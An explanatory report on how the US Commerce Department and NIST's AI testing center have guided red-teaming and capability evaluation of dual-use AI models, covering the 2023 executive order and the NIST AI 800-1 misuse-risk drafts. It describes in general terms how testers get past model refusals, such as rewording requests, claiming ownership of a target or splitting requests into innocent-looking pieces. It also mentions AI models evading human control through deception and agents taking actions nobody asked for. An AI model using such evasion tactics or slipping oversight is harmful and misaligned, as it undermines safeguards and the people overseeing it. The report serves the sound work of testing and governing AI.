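# Commerce Department guidance on red-teaming AI models and auditing their cyber and biological capabilities

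## The 2023 order to the Commerce Department and the terms it used

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which gave US federal agencies instructions on artificial intelligence. Two of the instructions were for the Department of Commerce and concerned testing powerful AI models. Commerce had to write guidelines to help developers red-team their own systems, which means attacking them to find flaws. It also had to start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but some of the work continued and much of the vocabulary remained in use.

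Both jobs fell to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside Commerce. NIST calibrates instruments, sells reference materials to laboratories and runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. Its AI testing unit has had three names, so this report calls it "the center."

The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*), and NIST (2025) confirmed that the center would stay within the agency. An order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by October 2026 the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

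### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

"Dual-use" is an old export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. A "foundation model" is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. Section 3(k) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" by five conditions.

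Four of the criteria cover how the model is built and how widely it can be used. It must be trained on broad data, which excludes a system trained only on one hospital's scans. Its training "generally uses self-supervision", which means that the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, so nobody has to label each example by hand. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and that help determine the model's outputs. It must also be usable across a wide range of contexts.

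The parameter count is a crude criterion. A specialised model trained on genetic sequences may be much smaller and serve a single field, which would put it outside the definition even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. The order's drafters evidently knew that such models needed separate treatment, because they set the computing threshold for the reporting duty a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

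The remaining condition is that the model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The words about modification matter because anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can train it further to add a skill or remove its refusals. A developer therefore can't avoid the definition by releasing a model that falls just short of a dangerous ability. The order does not define how small a modification counts as easy or what "high levels of performance" means.

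Three examples follow:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, against a wide range of targets;
- allowing a model to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The weapons example concerns a model that helps non-experts do what they could not have managed alone. It does not cover help for a trained virologist, though the general wording could. The cyber example does not depend on the user's expertise. It concerns automation and the breadth of the targets, and a model could meet it while working almost by itself. So biological testers have usually needed to know how much a model helps a person, while cyber testers can often learn a good deal by setting the model to work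 on a target.

Commerce's guidance has covered evasion of human control less, and its 2025 draft on dual-use models dealt with deliberate misuse by people. The subject returned on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these practices.

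Under the last sentence of the definition in section 3(k), a model still counts as dual-use if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards meant to keep users from its unsafe abilities. The model's status depends on what it can do. Here and in later guidance, a safeguard is any measure to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, or limiting who gets access.

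The definition is supposed to identify the models that most need testing, but nobody can know whether a model meets the danger condition without testing it. The order avoided this problem for the reporting duty by setting a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. It set no equivalent threshold for the testing guidelines, so NIST had only the definition's wording to work from.

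### The definition of red-teaming

The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy, and computer security specialists borrowed it for staged break-ins. Section 3(d) of the order defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A dedicated team most often does the testing, using an adversary's methods, and often works in a controlled environment with the developer's cooperation. The team might find harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behaviour, limitations of the system, and risks from misuse.

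The order's definition of red-teaming is very broad. It covers both testing a hiring tool for bias and trying to get instructions for a nerve agent out of a chatbot.

The red-teaming definition also concerns an AI *system*, whereas the dual-use definition concerns an AI *model*, and the order defines the two separately. The model is the component that turns inputs into outputs. The system is the whole product or tool that uses the model, and it may include filters and account checks. A red team that fails to break a chatbot learns much more about that chatbot than about what its model would do for someone who had a copy without the filters.

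Red-teamers can be people or tools. NIST (2026) described an automated system at the center that looks for ways to exploit a model through evolutionary search, which varies candidate attacks and builds on the ones that work best. The system measures how much effort a successful attack takes. NIST said it built the system because security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually the same for every model, and a real attacker has no reason to try only those tasks.

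Section 3(d) does not specify how hard testers must try. It sets no minimum number of attempts, no required level of skill or access, and no pass mark. A company could truthfully say it had red-teamed a model whether it spent an afternoon or three months on the testing. Commerce's guidelines were supposed to fill that gap.

### What Commerce had to produce, and by when

Section 4.1(a) set a 270-day deadline, which fell on 26 July 2024. Commerce had to act through NIST's director and coordinate with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

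Section 4.1(a)(ii) required Commerce to establish guidelines, "including appropriate procedures and processes", that would enable AI developers, especially those building dual-use foundation models, to run their own red-teaming tests. The purpose was the deployment of safe, secure and trustworthy systems. The task included guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of dual-use models, and work with Energy and the National Science Foundation to make testing environments available. It did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system.

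The evaluation task, in section 4.1(a)(i)(C), has softer wording. By the same deadline, Commerce had to be "launching an initiative" to produce guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI can do. The work had to concentrate on abilities that could make AI dangerous, and the order named cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. Read literally, the deadline applied to the launch, and the order set no date for finishing the benchmarks.

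The order did not explain what an audit was. Section 3 defines 33 terms, including "crime forecasting", "watermarking" and "self-healing networks", but not "audit", "evaluation" or "benchmark". The phrase "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities" applies both verbs to capabilities, although an auditor ordinarily checks someone's claim about a capability.

Under section 4.1(b), the Department of Energy also had the same 270 days as Commerce to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds. The tools had to cover nuclear, biological and chemical threats, as well as threats to critical infrastructure.

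NIST met the date with a draft. NIST's own account of its progress groups the red-teaming guidelines, the evaluation initiative and the testing environments together, and lists four products against them:

- the GenAI challenge, announced on 29 April 2024;
- ARIA, a programme for testing AI in its social setting, launched on 28 May;
- the first public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 26 July;
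- Dioptra, free software for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance, also on 26 July.

This reasonably meets the instruction to launch something, but it meets the instruction to "establish" guidelines less fully, because a draft out for comment establishes little. None of the four products is a benchmark of biological or offensive cyber capability.

### Testing capability, testing safeguards, and auditing

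People often use "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "audit" as if they meant the same thing. A model might be able to find an exploitable flaw in widely used server software but refuse when a user asks it to.

A capability evaluation measures whether the model can find the flaw. A model that refuses every request scores zero and looks harmless, so the testers want to avoid refusals. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that developers often give the center versions with safeguards reduced or removed for this reason. The testers then try to get the model's best performance through clearer instructions, software tools, repeated attempts or further training, a process called elicitation. If they put little effort into it, a low score may reflect their work more than the model's limits.

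A safeguard test uses the version that customers will get, with the refusals and filters switched on. The testers play a user who wants the flaw and keeps trying after the model refuses. They may claim to own the server, or split the request into pieces that look innocent. Such tricks work fairly often. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of the July 2024 document, warns that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an adversary rewords them.

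An audit comes after either kind of test. An independent party checks the developer's claims against a stated standard. It examines whether the model tested was the one the company released, whether the logs support the published score, and whether the testers had the time and tools that the report describes. The auditor may rerun part of the test to check those claims.

The developer might then announce that its model "does not help users attack servers". If the only evidence is a safeguard test, the claim is true only while the model keeps refusing, and it stops being true once someone obtains a version that doesn't refuse. A capability evaluation would show that the claim is false, because this model can find the flaw. An auditor who did not ask which test the developer relied on could approve the claim in good faith.

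Most safeguard testing is red-teaming in the order's sense. A capability evaluation may be too, if the testers approach the task as an adversary would, but one that consists of a fixed set of virology exam questions is hardly red-teaming.

### From capability to harm

Evaluators also have terms for how a capability could lead to harm. They usually begin with a threat profile, which describes who might misuse the model, what harmful task they would attempt, how the model would help, and what damage would follow. For example, a profile might start with a lone graduate student who tries to grow a dangerous virus and uses the model to troubleshoot failed experiments. Without a threat profile or something similar, a test score is hard to interpret because nobody has specified whose abilities it concerns.

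No laboratory can run that scenario as it stands, so evaluators substitute a proxy task, a safe exercise that requires similar skills, such as growing a harmless organism or spotting the error in a written protocol. The weakness of this method is that the proxy only resembles the real task, so a model may do well on the written protocol and still be of little use to someone doing the lab work.

Uplift is how much better someone does at the task with the model than with the resources they already have. Measuring it requires a comparison, typically between a group of people with the model and a group with, say, only the internet. The phrase "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" in the 2023 order implies such a comparison, but the order names no baseline. NIST did not release a first draft on the subject until 24 November 2026. That draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven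 Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February. "SI" is the new official term for AI.

Marginal risk, a related idea applied to society as a whole, is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. If a free scanner already finds the server flaw, a model that also finds it adds little risk. Critics reasonably object that a developer can use the concept to excuse almost any release, since something comparable is usually available already, and that a series of small additions can amount to a large one. But without the concept, an evaluator would have to count a chemistry textbook as a weapons risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft applies only to marginal risk.

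### Why the guidance is voluntary, and how it can gain force

NIST's guidance is voluntary, partly because NIST does not license AI models or fine the companies that make them, and partly because industry bodies customarily write most technical standards in the United States, with the government contributing expertise. NIST calls this the country's "private sector-led approach" in a report on how to judge whether AI standards work. The order took the same approach and called for NIST guidelines with "the aim of promoting consensus industry standards".

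The guidance in the later documents is also voluntary, so a developer breaks no rule by ignoring it. The January 2025 draft offers "voluntary guidelines" and leaves organisations to meet its objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the 2026 notice for a draft on running benchmarks, refers to "voluntary adoption".

A voluntary document can still become binding when someone else adopts it, most plainly through a contract. NIST writes security requirements for outside organisations whose computers hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and has published draft enhanced requirements and procedures for assessing them. When an agency puts such requirements into a contract, the supplier that signs it must meet them. This mechanism was familiar in 2023, although no comparable contract terms existed for red-teaming.

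Procurement works earlier, when the government chooses what to buy. NIST announced that the center has a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's purchasing. Under it, the center supports the evaluation of AI products for USAi, the GSA's AI service for agencies. A company that wants to sell through USAi has a commercial reason to do well on the center's tests, whatever their legal status.

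The 2023 order could have given NIST's guidance legal effect in two ways. First, companies developing potential dual-use models had to report their results in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, so the guidance would have shaped a compulsory report. The second concerned critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and other suitable security guidance into guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, White House officials were to coordinate steps to mandate all or part of them, by regulation or other means. A NIST document could therefore have become binding on an electricity company, for example, even though NIST itself would not have been the regulator.

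Voluntary standards can also gain force more slowly, by changing what courts and customers expect of a careful company. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter on the September 2026 order about "super intelligence", argues that the voluntary commitments six technology companies signed on the day of the order can, over time, shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Government testing guidance would probably have a similar effect, though a vague guideline gives a court little to hold a company to.

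### Revocation and what continued

On his first day back in office, Trump used Executive Order 14148 to revoke Executive Order 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January, he directed his advisers on science and technology, AI and crypto, and national security to immediately review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The center's second draft on misuse risk, dated January 2025, cited the order revoked that month as one of its three authorities, along with the National AI Initiative Act and a national security memorandum of October 2024.

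The means of compulsion that depended on the order lost their legal basis, but testing continued. Announcing the new name that June, Lutnick said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that standards would no longer limit innovators. Yet the duties that Commerce published with his announcement included unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The 2023 order had also used cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

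The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center a new mandate for this work. The plan names NIST in more than 25 recommended actions, including one to build and maintain evaluations related to national security. In its March 2026 update, NIST reported that the center was assessing models for "dual-use capabilities in cyber, chemical, and biological domains". The center also chaired a task force on such testing, whose members included the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

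According to the Congressional Research Service, some tasks in Executive Order 14409 of 2026 resemble those in the 2023 order. The 2026 order introduced the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold applied by the NSA's director. That threshold is classified, whereas the 2023 order's definition was public and had no numerical threshold for danger.

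## The draft guideline on misuse of dual-use models, 2024 to January 2025

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is the closest thing to a US government standard for red-teaming AI models, though it is a draft. The center released a first version on 26 July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order that had called for the guideline. NIST had apparently not finalised it by December 2026.

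The center, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, wrote the document mainly for the companies that first develop a model. It covers deliberate misuse from before training until after release, and red-teaming the safeguards is one of its 20 practices. This broad scope makes sense because a red team's report is of little use unless the company has decided beforehand which attackers it is worried about and will act on the result.

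The guideline has four layers: objectives, practices, recommendations and documentation. Objectives are outcomes to aim for, and practices are suggested ways to achieve them. Recommendations are details that often determine whether a practice works. Documentation consists of examples of records that could show whether a company followed a practice. The second draft has 20 practices, 94 recommendations and 36 items of documentation. Some recommendations are plain instructions, but many begin with "consider". Developers may substitute another practice for any of those listed and can record why it works at least as well.

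### The seven objectives

The developer should aim to:

1. identify potential misuse risk before developing the model;
2. plan how to manage that risk;
3. protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary;
4. measure the misuse risk that comes with releasing the model;
5. mitigate the risk before release;
6. monitor for misuse and respond to it;
7. disclose how it manages misuse risk.

The tests under Objective 4 depend on the threat profiles that the developer draws up under Objective 1. For each profile, the developer breaks the attack into a chain of tasks and notes where the model's abilities would matter. One ability may need several profiles. A footnote gives the example of automated searches for software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a state might use in different ways. Their budgets would also differ greatly, which affects how long a red team should work.

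### Practice 4.1: testing what the model can do

Practice 4.1 has eight recommendations on evaluating capabilities before release. The developer should test during training, after training, and again once the model is part of a product, because the product may give the model tools such as a web browser or the ability to run code.

A developer can start with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests, and move to slower and more precise ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest danger. The inexpensive tests are meant to show that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. If a model can't find a security flaw in ten lines of code, it very probably can't find one in a mail server with a million lines. But a model that finds the flaw in the short snippet might still be useless against the mail server, so the developer has to run the harder test. The center notes elsewhere in the draft that inexpensive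 benchmarks may point to a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm.

Experts in the field should help to write the tests, so that the tasks resemble real situations.

The center then recommends that evaluators try to draw out the model's full capabilities through better prompts, fine-tuning (further training on new data) or scaffolding (software around the model that lets it use tools or work in several steps). An attacker may still try harder than the testers did. The center recommends that evaluators account for any such gap when they interpret the results, but doesn't say how. An evaluator could satisfy this recommendation by reporting the score as a lower bound, by showing how the score rose with effort and whether it had levelled off, or by adding a one-sentence caveat.

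Testers should also keep the test material out of the training data and measure any overlap. A model trained on the answers will score too high. In a test for danger, this errs on the side of caution, but it makes comparisons with models that weren't trained on the answers unreliable.

The last two recommendations concern how far to trust the results. Developers should take into account that some methods are immature, and update their methods as the science improves. They should also compare test scores with the real-world record of similar models already in use. If enough such models are in use but information about their real-world performance is unavailable, the center suggests taking more measurements in a realistic setting.

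The developer then keeps three kinds of record:

- the tasks used for each threat profile, with the results and a representative part of the data;
- a description of each evaluation that would let someone reproduce it, including the prompts and the settings for running the model;
- an analysis of how the tasks relate to the capabilities and risks in question, including the uncertainties.

An outsider could rerun a test from the description alone. They would need the analysis to judge whether the test was worth running.

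### Choosing a test: Appendix C

In Appendix C, added in January 2025, the center classifies tests by five characteristics. The appendix lists options but does not prescribe a test for any particular threat.

| Characteristic | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Questions and answers; questions with tools; a computer system; conversation with people; a physical setting; a simulation | The model advises someone who carries out a laboratory procedure |
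| Grading | A known right answer; an expert or AI system with a rubric; an effect on the environment | An expert judges whether the model's instructions would help a malicious actor |
| The model's part | The model works alone; a person works with the model | Novices use the model to write instructions, which an expert grades |
| Conclusion | Absolute performance; performance relative to another model or to people | Two models attempt the same hacking exercises |
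| Relation to the misuse | A close match; a safe proxy; one step of the task; a task needing similar skills; an easier task | A person uses the model to make a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one |

How closely a test task resembles the misuse largely determines what its score can prove. An authorised break-in at a real company is very similar to a real attack. A safe proxy replaces the dangerous material but requires the same skill. Other tasks require only similar skills, and their scores become less reliable as evidence the more those skills differ from the ones needed for misuse. The center would use distantly related tasks only where a large error is acceptable.

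The center reasons that a model that does badly at one step will probably do badly at the whole task. That holds if the model has to do every step. The reasoning is weaker when a person does part of the work, because someone who can already do the step the model does badly only needs help with the others. Elsewhere in the draft, the center writes that harm often requires a chain of tasks and that a model may help with only some of them.

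This is one reason to test people and models together. According to the appendix, many tasks can't be divided simply between the person and the AI system, so only a test of both gives a directly meaningful result. Such a test needs participants and often laboratory space, so it costs much more than a set of questions. AI graders can reduce the cost, though the center warns that they may introduce errors.

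### Practice 4.2: red-teaming the safeguards

Under Practice 4.2, the developer tests whether attackers could get past the model's safeguards. The red team needs a realistic setting and a predetermined goal, which can be the misuse itself or a proxy task. The proxy must be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm, so that the team's failure is evidence that attackers would fail too.

When comparing the difficulty of a proxy task with that of the harmful task it stands in for, the developer has to count both the task itself and any obstacle that the safeguards add. A filter that reacts to the names of dangerous viruses will ignore a request about a harmless one, so the team may complete the proxy without triggering the filter. The proxy would then be easier than the harmful task, as the rule requires, but the exercise would not have tested the safeguard.

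The draft recommends that developers choose red-team members for their ability to succeed at the task, based on factors including expertise, independence from the developer, diverse perspectives and the absence of conflicting incentives. The team should have a clear task, a measure of success, and both incentives and accountability for completing it. A team that is paid the same whether or not it succeeds has less reason to keep trying after the model's first refusals.

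The developer should compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. It should give the team adequate resources "to the extent possible", and consider making up for any remaining gap with extra resources, more access or an easier task. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If the team lacks full information about how the safeguards work, the developer should state what is missing.

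Red-teamers also need legal protection, since a company's terms of service usually forbid what they do. The center suggests that the company waive those terms and the testers' legal liability. But a company can waive only its own claims, so if an attack also affected someone else's server, the waiver would not protect the tester against that server's owner.

Some attackers can only send requests through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to a model on the company's computers. Others may have the model's code and parameters. The center recommends finding the least access the team needs to succeed. If the team needs the parameters, for example, the company may be able to offer the model online but should hesitate to publish it for download. Developers should also consider testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a product.

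A test result can go out of date quickly, because someone may publish a way around the safeguards a week later. The developer should consider whether it would learn of such a flaw before the public did, and how fast it could fix the problem.

For each exercise, the developer records the risk, the goal, the team's composition and expertise, and the resources, access and time it had. The developer also summarizes the results at a high level and includes the team's interpretation, which is valuable because only the team knows whether it stopped for lack of ideas or lack of time.

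### The margin of safety

Under Objective 5, developers use the test results when deciding on release. In Appendix B, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests releasing models in stages, in addition to using refusals, filters and access limits. A developer might offer a model through an API before publishing its parameters, because parameters are very hard to recall once published. The appendix also covers protections outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

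Under Practice 5.3, a developer whose safeguards do not control the risk adequately should decide whether to change or delay the release. The developer should also consider leaving a "margin of safety", because attackers will keep learning how to misuse the model and evade its safeguards after release. The margin should be larger for more severe or less certain risks. The glossary's example is allowing for the extra time, resources and knowledge that attackers may have compared with a red team.

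The January draft awkwardly defines the margin as the difference between the risk that the developer estimates and the risk that the release will actually pose. A company can't measure that difference, and wouldn't need the margin if it could. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft defined the margin as the difference between the estimated risk and the most risk the organisation will accept, called its risk tolerance. A company can at least work with that definition, by adjusting its estimate for what the test missed and seeing how much room is left.

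### An invented example: 400 hours against 2,000

This example is invented, including the company and all the figures.

A company plans to offer a new model through an online service. With the safeguards off, the model can find and exploit flaws in mail-server software, so the company has trained it to refuse requests to do this and added a filter. The company's threat profile describes a gang of four criminals who would each spend about 500 hours on the attack, or 2,000 hours in total. Its red team has five people working for two weeks, or 400 hours in total.

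The company first has to compare the team with the gang, and finds that the gang has five times as long. It should then give the team more people or time if it can. If it can't, because nobody else with the right skills is free, it can still make the team's work easier. It could show the team the filter's verdict on every request, so that nobody has to guess why an attempt failed. It could also divide the attack into steps, and count it as a partial success if the team gets the model to identify the flaw, even without a working exploit. The team would attack a proxy, an isolated test server with a flaw at least as easy to exploit as those on real servers.

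If the team gets past the safeguards after 250 hours, the company should improve them and consider testing again, because the gang has far more time than that.

A failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose each block of 400 hours has an independent 20% chance of success. The red team, which has one block, would fail 80% of the time. The gang has five blocks, so its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. To keep the gang's chance below 10%, the chance per block would have to be about 2%, and the red team would then fail 98% of the time. One failed exercise can hardly distinguish these cases, because failure is likely in both.

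Real attacks do not follow this formula. Later hours become less productive as attackers run out of obvious tricks, but attackers also learn the system and can use methods that others publish. The draft's main text gives no figure for how much extra access makes up for 1,600 missing hours. The company has to justify its own figure and should account for any remaining gap in its margin of safety.

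If the team fails, the company's records might include:

- **Risk and goal:** a criminal gang uses the model to break into mail servers; the team's goal is a working exploit on the test server.
- **Team:** five people, their expertise, and any ties to the company.
- **Resources and access:** 400 hours, use of the model through the API, and sight of the filter's verdicts, but no access to the parameters.
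- **Missing information:** the team did not know how the company had trained the filter.
- **Result:** no working exploit, although the model identified the flaw twice; the team believes that it ran out of time.
- **Release decision:** why the company considers the risk to be within its tolerance, including its allowance for the missing 1,600 hours.

The documentation list for Practice 4.2 includes the red team's time but not the attacker's. The attacker's 2,000 hours would appear in the threat profile, if anywhere, so someone who received only the red-team record would have nothing to compare with the red team's 400. A careful company would put both figures in the same record.

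### What changed from the July 2024 draft

NIST took comments on the first draft until 9 September 2024, according to *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) responded on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford.

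In addition to Appendix C, the center added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse to the second draft, according to NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The new text gives more weight to marginal risk and more attention to open models, whose parameters anyone can download. A new chapter sets out roles for other groups, including cloud providers, app stores and outside auditors.

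The announcement does not mention that the center also loosened several recommendations. These are the ones that matter most for testing:

| Matter | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Define a threshold for each threat profile | Consider risk in the context of the organisation's tolerances |
| The red team's independence | Rely on external experts who are meaningfully independent | Consider independence among other factors |
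| Gaps between the team and an attacker | Account for them explicitly when interpreting the result | Resource the team as far as possible, and consider compensating for what remains |
| How long a result holds | State the period to which it applies | Consider what may become public about evading the safeguards |
| Legal protection | Consider waivers and indemnity | Consider waivers |
| Options if the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |

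The loss of indemnity matters because indemnity, unlike a waiver, commits a company to covering a tester's liability, which could include claims from other people.

The most important change is probably in the first recommendation of Practice 4.2. Under the July 2024 version, a developer that wanted to justify the judgement that an attacker was unlikely to succeed had to verify that an adequately resourced red team could not misuse the model. Under the January 2025 version, the developer only has to evaluate whether such a team can misuse it. The test is much the same, but the recommendation no longer links its result to the claim that an attacker is unlikely to succeed.

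Other changes made the text stricter or clearer. The first draft called for testing systems "reasonably optimized" for the task, while the second calls for testers to maximise performance and names fine-tuning as one way to do so. The second draft also adds a performance measure for the red team and suggests testing with and without safeguards.

Particular changes are hard to trace to particular commenters. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the advice for the wider supply chain and the greater detail on timelines, which matched its earlier feedback.

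In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended reorganising the objectives around a model's life cycle. The center kept the original order and added a diagram matching the objectives to stages of the cycle.

Some requests led to little or no change in the main text. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended addressing systems of several AI agents, where misuse can spread from one agent to the next, but the second draft's practices do not cover such systems. It also called for a way to report incidents after release. That criticism was less fair, because the July draft already recommended reporting misuse to incident databases, though the second draft extends reporting channels to the public.

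In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, accepted that this draft was about misuse. MIRI wanted later guidance to cover accidents and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The second version of the draft still excludes accidents.

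### Thresholds and pass marks

Neither draft sets a maximum level of risk for a model or a passing score. A developer could follow every recommendation, find that its red team succeeded in half of its attempts, and still decide that the risk was tolerable.

The center had a fair reason not to choose numbers. Suppose 30% of novices complete a proxy task with a model's help. Whether that should stop a release depends on how many people would attempt the real task, what else would stand in their way, and how bad the outcome would be. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) urged the center to recognise how limited the measurement of misuse risk still was, and to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. In a footnote to the second draft, the center similarly acknowledges that the state of the science may make some objectives difficult to achieve fully.

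This is a reason for the government not to set a number, but it does not explain why the center dropped its recommendation that each developer set its own threshold. Even while the science is immature, a company can write down, before testing, which result would make it hold back a model. If it waits until after testing, it can choose a tolerance that fits the result. As partial checks, the January draft still recommends that developers record their criteria for matching safeguards to capabilities and the concrete steps they will take if the safeguards prove inadequate.

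### Open models and marginal risk

Open models are a difficult case for any guideline on safeguards, because anyone with the parameters can remove the safeguards. NIST presented the second draft as proportionate for developers of open models and said it supported both open and closed models.

The text mostly supports this. As in the first draft, protection against theft applies only where necessary, so a company need not guard parameters it plans to release. Appendix B suggests that open developers collect reports of misuse and work with the platforms that host their models. It also warns that a developer has very few options once the parameters are widely available. But the center removed a July recommendation to look for other ways of monitoring misuse when attackers run a model on their own machines. This is a loss because open developers can't monitor such use through an API.

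The guideline's most useful advice on open models is in its red-teaming practice, though the practice does not single them out. A developer that tests at every level of access will find out what an attacker could do with the parameters. For an open model, this result matters most, and a good score for the online version does not show that the model is safe.

Measuring marginal risk could undo some of this, because the baseline under Practice 1.3 includes existing models and so rises with every capable model that someone releases. The practice sets no starting date, so a critic could object that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The center recommends updating the assessment as the wider world changes, and a developer could use those updates to track the total increase, but the text doesn't require this.

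### Small developers

The draft's 94 recommendations look like a lot for a firm of 20 people. Red teams are expensive, and the center acknowledges that organisations may lack expertise in areas such as biological weapons, or any way to get it. SIIA's complaint that the first draft assumed dual-use models are all alike is also relevant here.

The guideline is voluntary, which lightens the burden on developers, and the second draft adds that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. Few small firms train a model that meets the definition from scratch. More of them adapt another developer's model, and they can start from that developer's information and concentrate on the safeguards and monitoring for their own product. A firm can also run cheap tests first, which may make the expensive ones unnecessary.

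Small firms face the most difficulty when their cheap tests come back positive, because they then need specialists and perhaps a laboratory. The draft does not offer them a reduced version of a red-team exercise. Arguably it should not, since an attacker would have the same 2,000 hours whatever the size of the developer. Such firms need a shared service or public help with testing. The draft suggests that government agencies foster a body of outside evaluators, which would be a start.

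### Outside assessors

The second draft gives outside evaluators and auditors a larger role but less power. Its new chapter on the supply chain names them as a group that can help define standards and formalise reliable audits. They can work from the documentation, particularly the records on threat profiles, testing, release decisions and monitoring.

Outside parties have no assured access to a developer's records. A developer may limit what it shares if the details are sensitive, in some cases sharing them only with national security authorities. The first draft called for developers to share information with independent recipients who could hold them to account, for instance by publicly disclosing their failings. The second draft instead recommends sharing information with other developers, deployers and similar parties, as appropriate, to advance the science.

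The center's recommendations help researchers somewhat more after a model is released. It recommends that companies publicly promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. It also suggests that companies pay bounties for reported flaws and give vetted researchers access to versions with fewer safeguards. These measures could reveal a weakness, but only once the model is in use. Before release, a company can comply with the January draft by using a red team made up entirely of its own employees.

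### The draft's present status

On 4 February 2025, two weeks after the order was revoked, NIST updated its announcement, which still invited comments on the draft until 15 March. Respondents included the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group (CDT, 2025), and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which submitted *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues, 2025).

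NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the center's web page for such documents, lists NIST AI 800-1 as a second public draft, but the page dates from January 2025. No final version had been found by December 2026, and it is unclear whether the center still plans to finish one. Revocation alone would not prevent the center from doing so, since the draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act.

The center has meanwhile continued the series with other documents, including NIST AI 800-2 on running benchmarks. By June 2026, NIST had announced NIST AI 800-4, which draws on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. The center drew on older cybersecurity guidance for its October 2026 practices on agent incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists NIST's incident-response framework, its general Cybersecurity Framework and the center's own experience testing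 frontier models among the sources.

A company can still use the January 2025 draft, and an auditor could check the company's records against the draft's documentation lists. But NIST AI 800-1 is unfinished, and readers learn little from a company's claim to follow it unless the company also names the version and the practices it followed.

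## New guidance on how to measure, 2025 to spring 2026

After January 2025, the center wrote less about how companies should manage misuse and more about how evaluators should measure what a model can do. Most of this guidance is in two documents from early 2026: NIST AI 800-2, a draft on running automated benchmarks, and NIST AI 800-3, a published report on the statistics of benchmark scores. Both help readers judge whether a test supports the claims based on it, but neither sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

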